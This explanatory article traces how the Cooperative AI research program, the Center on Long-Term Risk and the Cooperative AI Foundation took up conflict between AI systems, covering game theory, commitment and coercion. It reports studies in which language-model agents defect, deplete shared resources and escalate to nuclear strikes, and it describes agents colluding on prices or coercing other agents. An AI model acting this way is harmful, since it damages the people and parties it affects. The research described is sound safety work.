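# How the Cooperative AI research program took up conflict reduction among AI systems

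## Two research agendas and the foundation that connected them

Cooperative AI is a research program on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare. It got its name in 2020, when *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that AI researchers should treat cooperation as a field of study in its own right. Part of the program concerns conflict between AI systems that act for different people. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, had published an agenda on that problem some months before the paper was finished, mainly because it fears that such conflict could cause suffering on a vast scale. Since 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that funds much of the field, has drawn on people from both research efforts.

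Suppose the owner of an empty warehouse and a firm that needs one each have an AI agent negotiate the rent. The owner and the firm are the principals, the parties the agents act for. The owner would accept any rent above $8,000 a month. The owner's agent does not know the most the firm can pay, but judges it equally likely to be $9,000 or $12,000. If the agent asks for $9,000, the firm will accept in both cases and the owner gains $1,000 a month. If it asks for $12,000 and refuses to move, the owner has a half chance of gaining $4,000, for an average gain of $2,000. An agent that serves its owner well therefore asks for $12,000. If the firm's limit is actually $9,000, its agent walks away and the building stays empty, although a rent of $8,500 would have suited both principals. The firm's agent could say that $9,000 is its limit, but an agent with $12,000 to spend would say the same, so the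 owner's agent has no reason to believe it.

This is a mixed-motive situation because the parties' interests partly agree (both want a lease) and partly clash (over the rent). The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can do better without another doing worse. Every rent from $8,000 to $9,000 is on the frontier, since each extra dollar for the owner is one less for the firm. Leaving the warehouse empty is not, because both parties would do better with a lease at a rent between those two figures.

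Neither agent misbehaved, so AI alignment, the effort to make a machine want what its principal intends, would correct nothing in either of them. Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal and the machine below it. They treat "horizontal" problems, among several principals whose preferences all count, as central to Cooperative AI. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk likewise hold that alignment with each principal's intentions is not enough to prevent conflict that the principals would reject. They add that the two problems overlap. If an AI learns a preference for conflict from its training data against its developers' wishes, it is misaligned, and better alignment would remove that preference.

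### The order of events

Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019. That December, CLR began posting its own agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, written by Jesse Clifton. The announcement was titled *EAF Research agenda* because CLR was then a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. CLR moved its operations to an independent British charity only at the end of 2021, according to its *Transparency* page. The complete agenda came out in January 2020. Clifton sought technical and governance measures to avoid conflict between "transformative" AI systems, those powerful enough to alter the long-run course of civilization. He drew on international relations, game theory, behavioural economics and machine learning, among other fields.

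The Cooperative AI side went public later. From 4 June 2020, some of the paper's authors circulated a statement of aims to people who might help organise a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The statement, published that September, already used the term Cooperative AI and named coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative skills. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) appeared on 11 June and set out an agenda for how technical AI research could attend to humanity's survival. The workshop, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), took place on 12 December. It invited papers on commitment problems and bargaining agents, among other topics, and its invited speakers included James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who studies why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. The finished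 Dafoe paper is dated 15 December 2020.

Its reference list runs to many pages but does not include Clifton's agenda, and the acknowledgements do not mention Clifton. The list does include Critch and Krueger's agenda, which came out five months after Clifton's. A footnote describes that agenda as coming from the AI safety community and as concerned in part with cooperation, and the authors thank Critch for comments.

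Because the August 2019 draft of the Dafoe paper predates CLR's published agenda, the agenda is very unlikely to have prompted the paper. It may still have affected the text during the sixteen months of work that followed. A missing citation is only weak evidence against this, because authors read things they do not cite and pick up ideas in conversation. Influence in the other direction is just as undocumented, since nothing in the public record shows that Clifton saw the 2019 draft.

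The similarity between the two agendas may owe more to shared reading. Dafoe and colleagues cite Fearon's 1995 article on rationalist explanations for war. The same line of thought appears in the discussion below the introduction to the Effective Altruism Foundation version of Clifton's agenda. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to honour a settlement later, so a rival in relative decline may prefer to fight now. Two groups applying this literature to AI could easily have arrived at similar questions independently.

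The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), at least, knew of the other program by March 2021. Its update that month, *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, pointed readers to the Cooperative AI and ARCHES agendas as examples of work with motives other than s-risks (risks of suffering on a cosmic scale). The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, lists Clifton's agenda, the Dafoe paper and ARCHES among the earlier work behind current thinking on risks from many interacting agents. That list was compiled in hindsight and does not show who had read whom in 2020.

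### The foundation and its funder

A comment in *Nature* on 4 May 2021 announced the new foundation. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, committed $15 million to it. The Center became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. It held assets of around $200 million at the time of the first name change, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* entry.

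In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation listed five prospective trustees: Allan Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. All but Donnelly had helped to organise the NeurIPS workshop five months earlier, so the prospective board came mostly from the Cooperative AI side.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) exists to support research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all. It uses the term to mean the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to define it fully. CAIF uses "advanced AI" to mean today's best systems, the powerful ones it expects over the next ten to twenty years, and the people and organisations around them.

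One of the foundation's funding principles bears directly on conflict, though its mission statement does not mention the subject. CAIF wants "differential progress," meaning faster advances in skills that raise welfare across a wide range of settings than in skills that serve harm equally well. Its example is commitment, because an agent that can bind itself to a fair agreement can also bind itself to carry out a threat. A funder that paid for every cooperative skill without considering how it could be misused could end up equipping AI systems for coercion.

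In its own profile on the site Idealist, Macroscopic Ventures lists its priorities as AI, long-term risks from fanatical ideologies and malevolent actors, and animal welfare. Its AI priorities are governance, policy, the welfare of AI systems and cooperative AI. It puts its grants and investments at up to $100 million a year. The profile gives no reason for prioritising cooperative AI and mentions neither s-risks nor CLR. The *Macroscopic Ventures* entry on the wiki of the EA Forum, an online forum for the effective altruism movement, is more specific, though it carries less weight than a statement of purpose from the funder itself. The entry, last edited in April 2026, describes the organisation as focused partly on existential risks from conflict, with cooperative AI as one means of reducing them. It also records past grants to both CLR and CAIF.

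The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) lists Macroscopic among its institutional donors, along with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. According to CLR's *Team* page, Jonas Vollmer co-founded CLR in 2013, used to lead it as co-executive director, and later co-founded and co-led Macroscopic.

In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) described stepping down as executive director after coming to doubt that anyone can tell whether efforts against s-risks reduce suffering or add to it. Clifton took a part-time job with the funder, then still called Polaris, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare and help with its grants on AI. By 2026 Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda, was a grantmaker at Macroscopic and a trustee of both CLR and CAIF.

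People have moved between the organisations at other levels too. Lewis Hammond, CAIF's research director, was a summer research fellow at CLR in 2021. Caspar Oesterheld, a CLR researcher from 2016 to 2018 who still advises the charity, is assistant director of the university lab that received CAIF's first major grant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's main report on the subject, drew heavily on both groups. Clifton is its third author. Its other authors include Hammond, Oesterheld, Alan Chan and Euan McLean, who had all spent time at CLR as researchers or fellows, and Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who were among the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper.

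These connections consist of shared money and people. They do not show that CLR played a part in the $15 million commitment, or that the funder intended CAIF to reduce s-risks. In its 2021 statement, the funder mentioned the quality of life of future generations and otherwise endorsed CAIF's mission in CAIF's own words. CLR does not dominate CAIF's board either. Of the six trustees in May 2026, only Clifton came from CLR. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield had stayed on. Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, also a co-author of the 2020 paper, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, had joined. Amodei and Donnelly were no longer members.

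### What the foundation has paid for

The Cooperative AI Foundation described seventeen grants in two announcements, one last updated in December 2024 and the other in July 2025. The grants below are the ones most closely related to conflict.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | 2021–2025 | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab |
| University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Negotiation, deception and cooperation in language models |
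| University of Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–2026 | Measuring how cooperative AI agents are in mixed-motive settings |
| Harvard University | $213,707 | 2024–2027 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | How AI agents acquire spite and other goals about other agents |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 Swedish kronor | 2025–2026 | Measuring coercive capabilities |
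| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 Swedish kronor | 2025 | Risks to international peace from interacting AI agents |

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab came first. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who had co-organised the 2020 workshop, leads it. Its task is to develop game theory for advanced autonomous agents in order to understand how to avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation between them. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) backed the lab with half a million dollars. According to the foundation's *Announcements*, the Center for Emerging Risk Research promised the lab another $3 million directly.

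Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala, is developing practical ways to measure the capabilities that let an AI system coerce others, and modelling the risks at different levels of capability. Differential progress is difficult because some of these capabilities, such as making one's commitments credible, are also essential for cooperation, so a developer cannot simply remove them. With a usable measure, developers could at least assess how capable of coercion the systems they are building are.

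In the Harvard project, Finale Doshi-Velez's team wants to help people who negotiate in humanitarian crises, where many parties form and re-form coalitions over several rounds. Learning algorithms will search for coalition strategies that serve more than one goal, while language models extract key facts from unstructured case files. The researchers plan to test the method on lay users in made-up scenarios and then on teams of real frontline negotiators. The project uses AI to help with conflict between humans, which is within the scope of Cooperative AI but fairly far from CLR's concern with AI systems that fight or threaten each other.

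The seventeen grants total about $3.7 million at 2025 exchange rates, of which roughly $200,000 went to the three projects directly addressing spite, coercion or international security. This proportion is only a rough guide, because the foundation warned that its lists might be incomplete and had yet to publish four more grants from 2025, and because the Carnegie Mellon work on cooperation failure is also relevant to conflict. Still, most of the money has gone to research on cooperation in general, such as how agents learn norms, infer each other's intentions or adapt to new partners.

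By May 2026 the foundation had eleven staff, with David Norman as managing director and Hammond in charge of research, and had added fellowships for doctoral students. Its largest recent undertaking is a joint fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. The foundation announced the fund, which Google's charitable arm also supports, on 11 June 2026. Schmidt Sciences manages the call for proposals, which offers up to $1 million per project, with decisions due in autumn 2026.

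The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* concerns large populations of agents deployed by many different principals. It relies on the argument from the warehouse case that work on the safety and alignment of individual models is "insufficient". It mentions conflict as background, as one of several dangers alongside collusion, instability and new security holes. The call sets four priorities: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure through which agents establish identity, reputation and commitments, and methods of oversight. None of the four focuses mainly on conflict, though the work on commitments comes closest to the causes of conflict that Clifton and Dafoe wrote about in 2020.

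## How the 2020 paper explains failures of cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues define a problem of cooperation as a situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They attribute most failures to agents lacking information they can trust or being unable to bind themselves to a deal. Both explanations come from the research on war that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also used.

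*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives the field a precise scope to keep it from absorbing neighbouring ideas such as trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. It takes each agent's basic preferences as given and asks how agents with those preferences can do better together. This scope largely excludes alignment, the vertical problem, and the control of machines whose preferences turn out wrong. The remaining horizontal problems involve bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment. According to the paper, alignment researchers give these topics relatively little attention.

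This choice of scope is limiting when an agent has come to enjoy harming its rivals, because a researcher who takes that preference as given can only look for deals that work around it.

### The pull of zero-sum games

Strategic situations differ in how far the parties' interests overlap. In chess or two-player poker, one side's gain is always the other's loss. Such games are rare. If two players have two options each and only their rankings of the four outcomes matter, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Chess also cannot produce the harmful failures that concern Cooperative AI, because every result of a chess game is on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other result would be better for both players.

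Many of the best-known achievements in multi-agent AI came from games in which the players' interests conflict completely. To see whether the wider literature had the same focus, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to group multi-agent papers by type, then counted how often other papers cited each type. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training an agent through rewards), about 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on purely conflicting interests. The share was 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

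Keywords classify papers only roughly, but a gap this wide would probably remain even if a fair number of papers were misclassified. The gap is weaker evidence that researchers were neglecting cooperation because, as the paper acknowledges, work on zero-sum games can supply methods for other settings. For example, a technique developed for poker later improved algorithms for mixed-motive games.

### Four capabilities

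The paper's main analysis covers four capabilities that help agents cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues use small games to illustrate the differences between them.

Cooperation can fail because agents don't know what others want or will do, a problem that understanding addresses. In the paper's example, two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The first is happy with either problem as long as they work together, while the second prefers C whatever the first does. The first researcher gets 1 from joint work on either problem, 0 from working alone on D and -0.1 from working alone on C. If the first researcher thinks the chance of the second choosing C is below about 52%, the first will choose D, and both will lose by working apart. If the first knows the second's preferences, the first will choose C and they will work together.

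Communication helps when the players know each other's preferences but not each other's plans. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both go after a stag score 1 each. A hunter who goes after hare scores 0, and one who hunts stag alone scores -1.2, so both may settle for hare out of caution. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both do best by hunting stag. Communication is less useful when interests clash. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver gains from claiming that they will never swerve, so the other has reason to ignore the claim, just as the warehouse owner's agent had reason to doubt the tenant's stated limit. Possible remedies include trusted mediators, cryptographic tools that reveal one fact while hiding the rest, and costly signals, which are actions that a bluffer would lose too much by imitating.

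Commitment is the ability to bind oneself. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly cannot steer leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. The other driver swerves and loses, which prevents the crash. If both drivers lock their wheels at the same moment, they collide.

Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that structure behaviour. They address the same causes of failure across a whole population, rather than a separate cause. For example, a court makes promises binding, and a reputation system supplies information about strangers.

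### Why better information is sometimes useless

The case for treating commitment separately rests on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and neither can commit to a choice in advance. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| First player defects | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

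If the second player cooperates, the first gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first gets 0 by defecting and -0.5 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, and the same holds for the second player, so both defect and get 0 when they could have had 1 each. Both already know every payoff, so more information would not help. Talking would not help either, because each player would still gain by breaking a promise to cooperate.

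Suppose the first player can make a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the second does. The second player then gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it cooperates. The commitment has to be conditional, because if the first player committed to cooperate no matter what, the second would defect and get 1.5. The commitment also works only if the second player believes it and the first player's move actually depends on the second's.

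Repeated play can have a similar effect. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever after. A player who defects gains 0.5 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so neither player gains by defecting as long as the chance of another round is at least one in three.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how language models behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three related games. They told six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to maximise their own points. In single games with no added mechanism, all but the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. The researchers then added mechanisms that can sustain cooperation between selfish players. They put average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates:

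| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Record of each partner's past moves | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on the players' moves | 0.80 |

The two mechanisms that bind the players' conduct or payoffs did best, as expected from the commitment argument. The models were instructed to be selfish, so the experiment is evidence about incentives, not about how the models would behave by default.

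### The link to Fearon's account of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that because both sides lose something by fighting, both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. An explanation of war between rational states therefore has to show what kept them from agreeing. Fearon defended two main answers. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a settlement. He found a third explanation, that the disputed thing cannot be divided, less compelling because states can usually offer side payments or trade one issue against another.

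Fearon's example of private information is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese government knew its forces were better than the Russians thought, but the Russians had no reason to believe it if it said so, and revealing its battle plans to convince them would have made winning harder.

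Fearon illustrated the commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repetition, which made cooperation possible above, does not help here because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other may not survive to retaliate.

States face the same problem when striking first brings a large enough advantage. In an invented example, two states dispute territory worth 1 in total. State A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. But if A wins 75% of the time when it attacks first and only 45% when B does, A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65. B will attack unless it keeps at least 0.45, which leaves at most 0.55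 for A. No split keeps both from attacking, although both would still prefer an enforceable agreement to war. Fearon doubted that leaders had reasoned in this extreme way even in July 1914, and expected first-strike advantages to matter mainly by narrowing the range of workable deals.

Dafoe and colleagues use Fearon's two causes to organise their capabilities. Understanding and communication deal with information, and commitment deals with the temptation to break a deal. But the paper's simpler games would matter less to the states in Fearon's theory, because Fearon thought a few states could easily solve a stag hunt by talking. For rational agents that can communicate, the hard cases are those in which someone gains by lying or breaking a promise. Existing AI systems also fail in simpler ways. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often missed the better outcome in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues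 added as a check.

### When the same skill makes threats credible

Dafoe and colleagues' most serious worry about their own program is that it could make AI systems better at coercion, which means using threats or force to get something from someone else. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and an agent that learns to recognise lies may also learn to lie.

Commitment is especially hard to separate from coercion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the first player gives up 0.5 by keeping the promise, because once the second player has cooperated, defecting would yield 1.5 instead of 1. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too. A device that makes an agent follow through anyway will therefore make both promises and threats believable. The two can also occur together. As Hammond and colleagues later pointed out, ransomware works better if the hacker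 can credibly promise to restore the data.

Cooperation also often depends on punishment. For example, people who sign a contract accept a penalty for breaking it. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, extends the point to social norms, which cannot function unless agents can punish violators.

Dafoe and colleagues answer the worry with the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill will tend to raise overall welfare. They give two theoretical arguments and a historical one for it.

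The first theoretical argument is that cooperation by definition benefits its participants, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that will often be smaller. This is plausible for trade, but less so for criminals who use anonymous markets or firms that collude on prices, because they profit by harming outsiders. The paper accepts that the balance between benefit and harm depends on the context and calls for research on it.

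Their other theoretical argument is that gains in cooperative skill add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched. They consider this argument strongest where coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. They extend it to destructive capabilities, which they think often cancel out through deterrence. They point out that destruction has not increased since nuclear weapons appeared, because leaders who have them became more cautious.

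The nuclear record is weak evidence for a general rule because it is only one history, and a single large nuclear war could reverse the conclusion. Deterrence also depends on credible threats, so better commitment devices could strengthen it while making any failure more automatic. Cancellation requires the parties to be roughly matched, which nobody can assume when some developers are well ahead of others.

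The historical argument is that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones, as in the transitions from single cells to many-celled organisms and from tribes to states. But a structure can spread without improving the lives of those inside it, and many states grew by conquest. Dafoe and colleagues themselves suggest that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so it is hard to read the record as showing that cooperation prevails over coercion.

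### Putting numbers on the hypothesis

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the hypothesis depends on the damage done by a carried-out threat. Suppose a new commitment technology raises the chance of a deal worth 1 from 80% to 95%, an expected gain of 0.15. Suppose it also raises the chance that someone carries out a threat from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the threat destroys 100, the expected loss rises by 0.1, and the technology is worth having, with a net gain of 0.05. If the threat destroys 1,000, the expected loss rises by 1, and the net effect is -0.85. The gain and the added loss are equal when the threat destroys 150.

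In both versions the technology helps far more often than it hurts. An observer who judged it by the typical interaction would approve of it even where the average result was a large loss. The observer would also be slow to discover the mistake from experience. Over a thousand interactions, the expected number of executed threats is one without the technology and two with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

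The deterrence argument is in effect that commitment devices would not raise the chance of an executed threat. If they lowered it from 0.1% to 0.05%, they would be worth 0.65 in the case where a threat destroys 1,000. The disagreement is therefore about how commitment devices affect rare events and how bad those events could be. CLR is concerned about executed threats because the harm could be enormous.

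### Favouring cooperation over coercion

Besides relying on the hypothesis, Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers could concentrate on capabilities that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and create no binding commitment. It is a candidate because listeners who gain nothing from the messages can stop listening. Other candidates are reputation systems, norms against lying and secure hardware that can verify what a machine observed.

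The 2020 paper tentatively suggests multilateral commitment devices, such as legal contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent. Their appeal is that the target of a threat would be unlikely to agree to it in advance, whereas a unilateral device lets an agent commit to a threat without anyone's consent. The results for contracts in the language-model experiment suggest that agreed commitments can achieve a good deal of cooperation. Unilateral commitments sometimes achieve less. Tewolde and colleagues cite a theoretical result that players will not reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they can only promise payments unilaterally.

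Consent is an imperfect safeguard, however, because two parties can sign a contract to harm a third, and a weak party may sign under pressure. The line between unilateral commitments and joint agreements is also blurred. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating American state promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have done the same. Dafoe and colleagues use the compact to show that a set of unilateral conditional promises can work like a joint agreement. A rule against unilateral conditional commitments would therefore also block some useful cooperation.

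The paper also proposes test environments for measuring how inclined AI agents are to coerce others, and raises the question of how agents should behave when they could gain from deception or threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation's grant to Uppsala University for measuring coercive capabilities covers part of this work. The foundation's research questions still include how far it is possible to develop the beneficial capabilities without the harmful ones.

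### The *Nature* comment

In May 2021, Dafoe, Graepel and colleagues made the case for the field to a wider scientific audience in *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, the *Nature* comment that also announced the foundation. Four of the 2020 paper's eight authors wrote it with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. They argued that AI research had long started from a machine in an environment without other agents, which was once sensible, but that AI systems would increasingly meet people and each other on roads, in markets and in cybersecurity. They also explained why researchers kept returning to zero-sum games: people prize them, progress is easy to measure, and a program can improve by playing opponents at its own level.

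Kate Larson and her colleagues thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The later experiments with language models are consistent with this view, since models that reason well about other problems still defected in one-off dilemmas when told to pursue their own score.

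Published accounts of the comment focus on social understanding and shared benefits, and contain little about threats. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, explicitly linked it to conflict in a review for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah thought that AI systems with better cooperative skills should be less prone to conflict, failed bargaining and races to commit first, but saw the most room for improvement in AI that helps people cooperate with each other. Shah was less sure about the comment's favoured method, training many agents together by reinforcement learning, and suggested that it might work better to train a large language model first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative.

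## How the 2025 report analyses conflict between AI agents

In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues asked which capabilities agents need to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) published in February 2025, instead examines how groups of agents fail. Lewis Hammond and 43 coauthors describe specific mechanisms of failure and, where they can, tie them to a historical event, a published result or a new experiment.

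Hammond and colleagues left out any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way. This excludes alignment as a subject, although they argue that capable, aligned agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together. They also say they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their report cannot settle whether the dangers outweigh the benefits. They warn that, because the report has so many authors, being listed as one does not imply endorsing every claim.

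### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The 2025 report classifies failures by whether the agents share goals and whether people want them to cooperate. When people want cooperation, a failure between agents with the same goal is miscoordination, and a failure between agents whose goals only partly overlap is conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when pricing programs that should undercut each other keep prices high together.

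Agents have the same goal only if they want the same outcome, as members of a team that wins or loses together do. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can have do not share a goal, even though each wants to win. People rarely share goals so completely, but a company can easily give many AI agents the same task.

One of the new experiments in the 2025 report shows how such agents can still fail. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

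The 2025 report defines conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is off the Pareto frontier. This covers a war, a lawsuit, an overfished lake and the empty warehouse. The report acknowledges that other writers often use the word more narrowly. Because the definition does not depend on severity or hostility, the statement that nearly all real interactions carry some potential for conflict is less alarming than it sounds.

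The definition fits successful threats badly. If a blackmailer demands $1,000 and the victim pays at once, money has changed hands but nothing has been destroyed. Neither party could do better without the other doing worse, so the outcome is on the frontier. Under the definition, blackmail counts as conflict only if the blackmailer carries out the threat or the parties waste resources on attack and defence. Hammond and colleagues nevertheless list coercion and extortion among the main forms of conflict.

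Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie, so one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. Where goals differ, the same improvements make an agent better at bluffing or exploiting a partner. They therefore say that conflict may get worse as capabilities improve, though they do not predict that it will.

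### How AI could lead to conflict

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting in a way that leaves the group worse off. Effort, law and social pressure often stop people from acting this way, but AI can remove some of those limits. For example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then cancel all but the one its user chooses. Assistants that constantly move their users' savings to the best offer could cause a bank run.

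In military settings the main concern is speed, because language models that advise commanders, or act for them, could escalate a crisis before anyone intends it. Hammond and colleagues add that a sufficiently robust system might avoid errors of judgment that have worsened human conflicts, because it could weigh more information and state its uncertainty more accurately.

AI could also make coercion easier. Surveillance tools could find private information for blackmail, and an agent could hack another agent and threaten to limit what the hacked agent can do. If attack improves faster than defence, such threats could become more common and harder to detect.

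The report also describes ways AI could settle disputes, such as by searching a wider range of possible deals, monitoring agreements or mediating. But rivals may adopt AI mainly to gain an advantage over each other, and agents that solve human cooperation problems may create more complex ones among themselves.

### How commitments prevent and cause conflict

AI systems may be able to make commitments that people cannot. For example, an AI negotiator could credibly commit to erasing a company's secrets after seeing them, while a human negotiator cannot be made to forget them. Software can also carry out promises with more complicated conditions than an ordinary contract covers.

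The same ability can cause conflict, and not only through threats. Suppose both sides of the warehouse negotiation know that any rent from $8,000 to $9,000 would suit them both. The owner's agent locks itself into refusing anything below $8,800, while the firm's agent locks itself into refusing anything above $8,200. Each is trying to win most of the $1,000 a month at stake, but no rent satisfies both commitments, so the building stays empty. An agent can do well by committing first and making sure the other knows, so both have a reason to commit before they have learned much about each other. This is usually called a commitment race.

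A commitment can also be carried out by mistake. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Retaliation was more credible because there would be little chance to stop it, but a launch triggered by a false alarm would have been just as hard to stop. If a commitment convinces others only when no human can intervene, governments and companies have a reason to remove human control.

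Hammond and colleagues propose deciding what kinds of commitments AI agents may make and in which domains, and keeping people involved where the stakes are high. They acknowledge that a human with a veto may not use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

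To limit agents' power to commit themselves, the report suggests designing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. This would make commitments less rigid but also less useful, because a rival who expects an agent to renegotiate has less reason to believe its promises or threats. The report also suggests infrastructure that builds trust without binding commitments, such as unique identifiers that let each agent acquire a reputation. An agent could still become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

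### The evidence in early 2025

Hammond and colleagues present thirteen case studies and classify five of them as conflict. Four of the five come from earlier research, and the fifth is Dead Hand. None of their own three experiments is about conflict, so their argument about conflict relies on other people's tests of models that are now old.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents, all running the same language model, share a resource for twelve months. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per agent, indefinitely. If the group takes 60 tons a month instead, the stock falls to 80 tons after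 one month and 40 after two, and the agents catch the last fish in the third.

The researchers tested 15 models on the lake, a pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in eight of its fifteen runs (53.3%). Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did so. Several used up the whole resource in the first month, so each agent got 20 units instead of the 120 it could have had over the year with restraint.

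Even an agent that cared only about its own total would have wanted the fish to last, so these failures were partly failures of reasoning. Piatti and colleagues attribute them largely to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. Greed could also do damage, as survival fell to 33.3% when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents.

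The 2025 report's main source on the risk of military escalation was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Three of its six authors also worked on the report. In each of the paper's simulations, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes.

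Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. They also described some of the nations as wanting to overturn the world order, so even the version without a crisis had a source of tension. One of the five models, GPT-4-Base, lacked the safety training of commercial products. Both this study and GovSim had copies of one model interact, so neither shows how agents from competing developers would treat each other.

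### Tests on newer models

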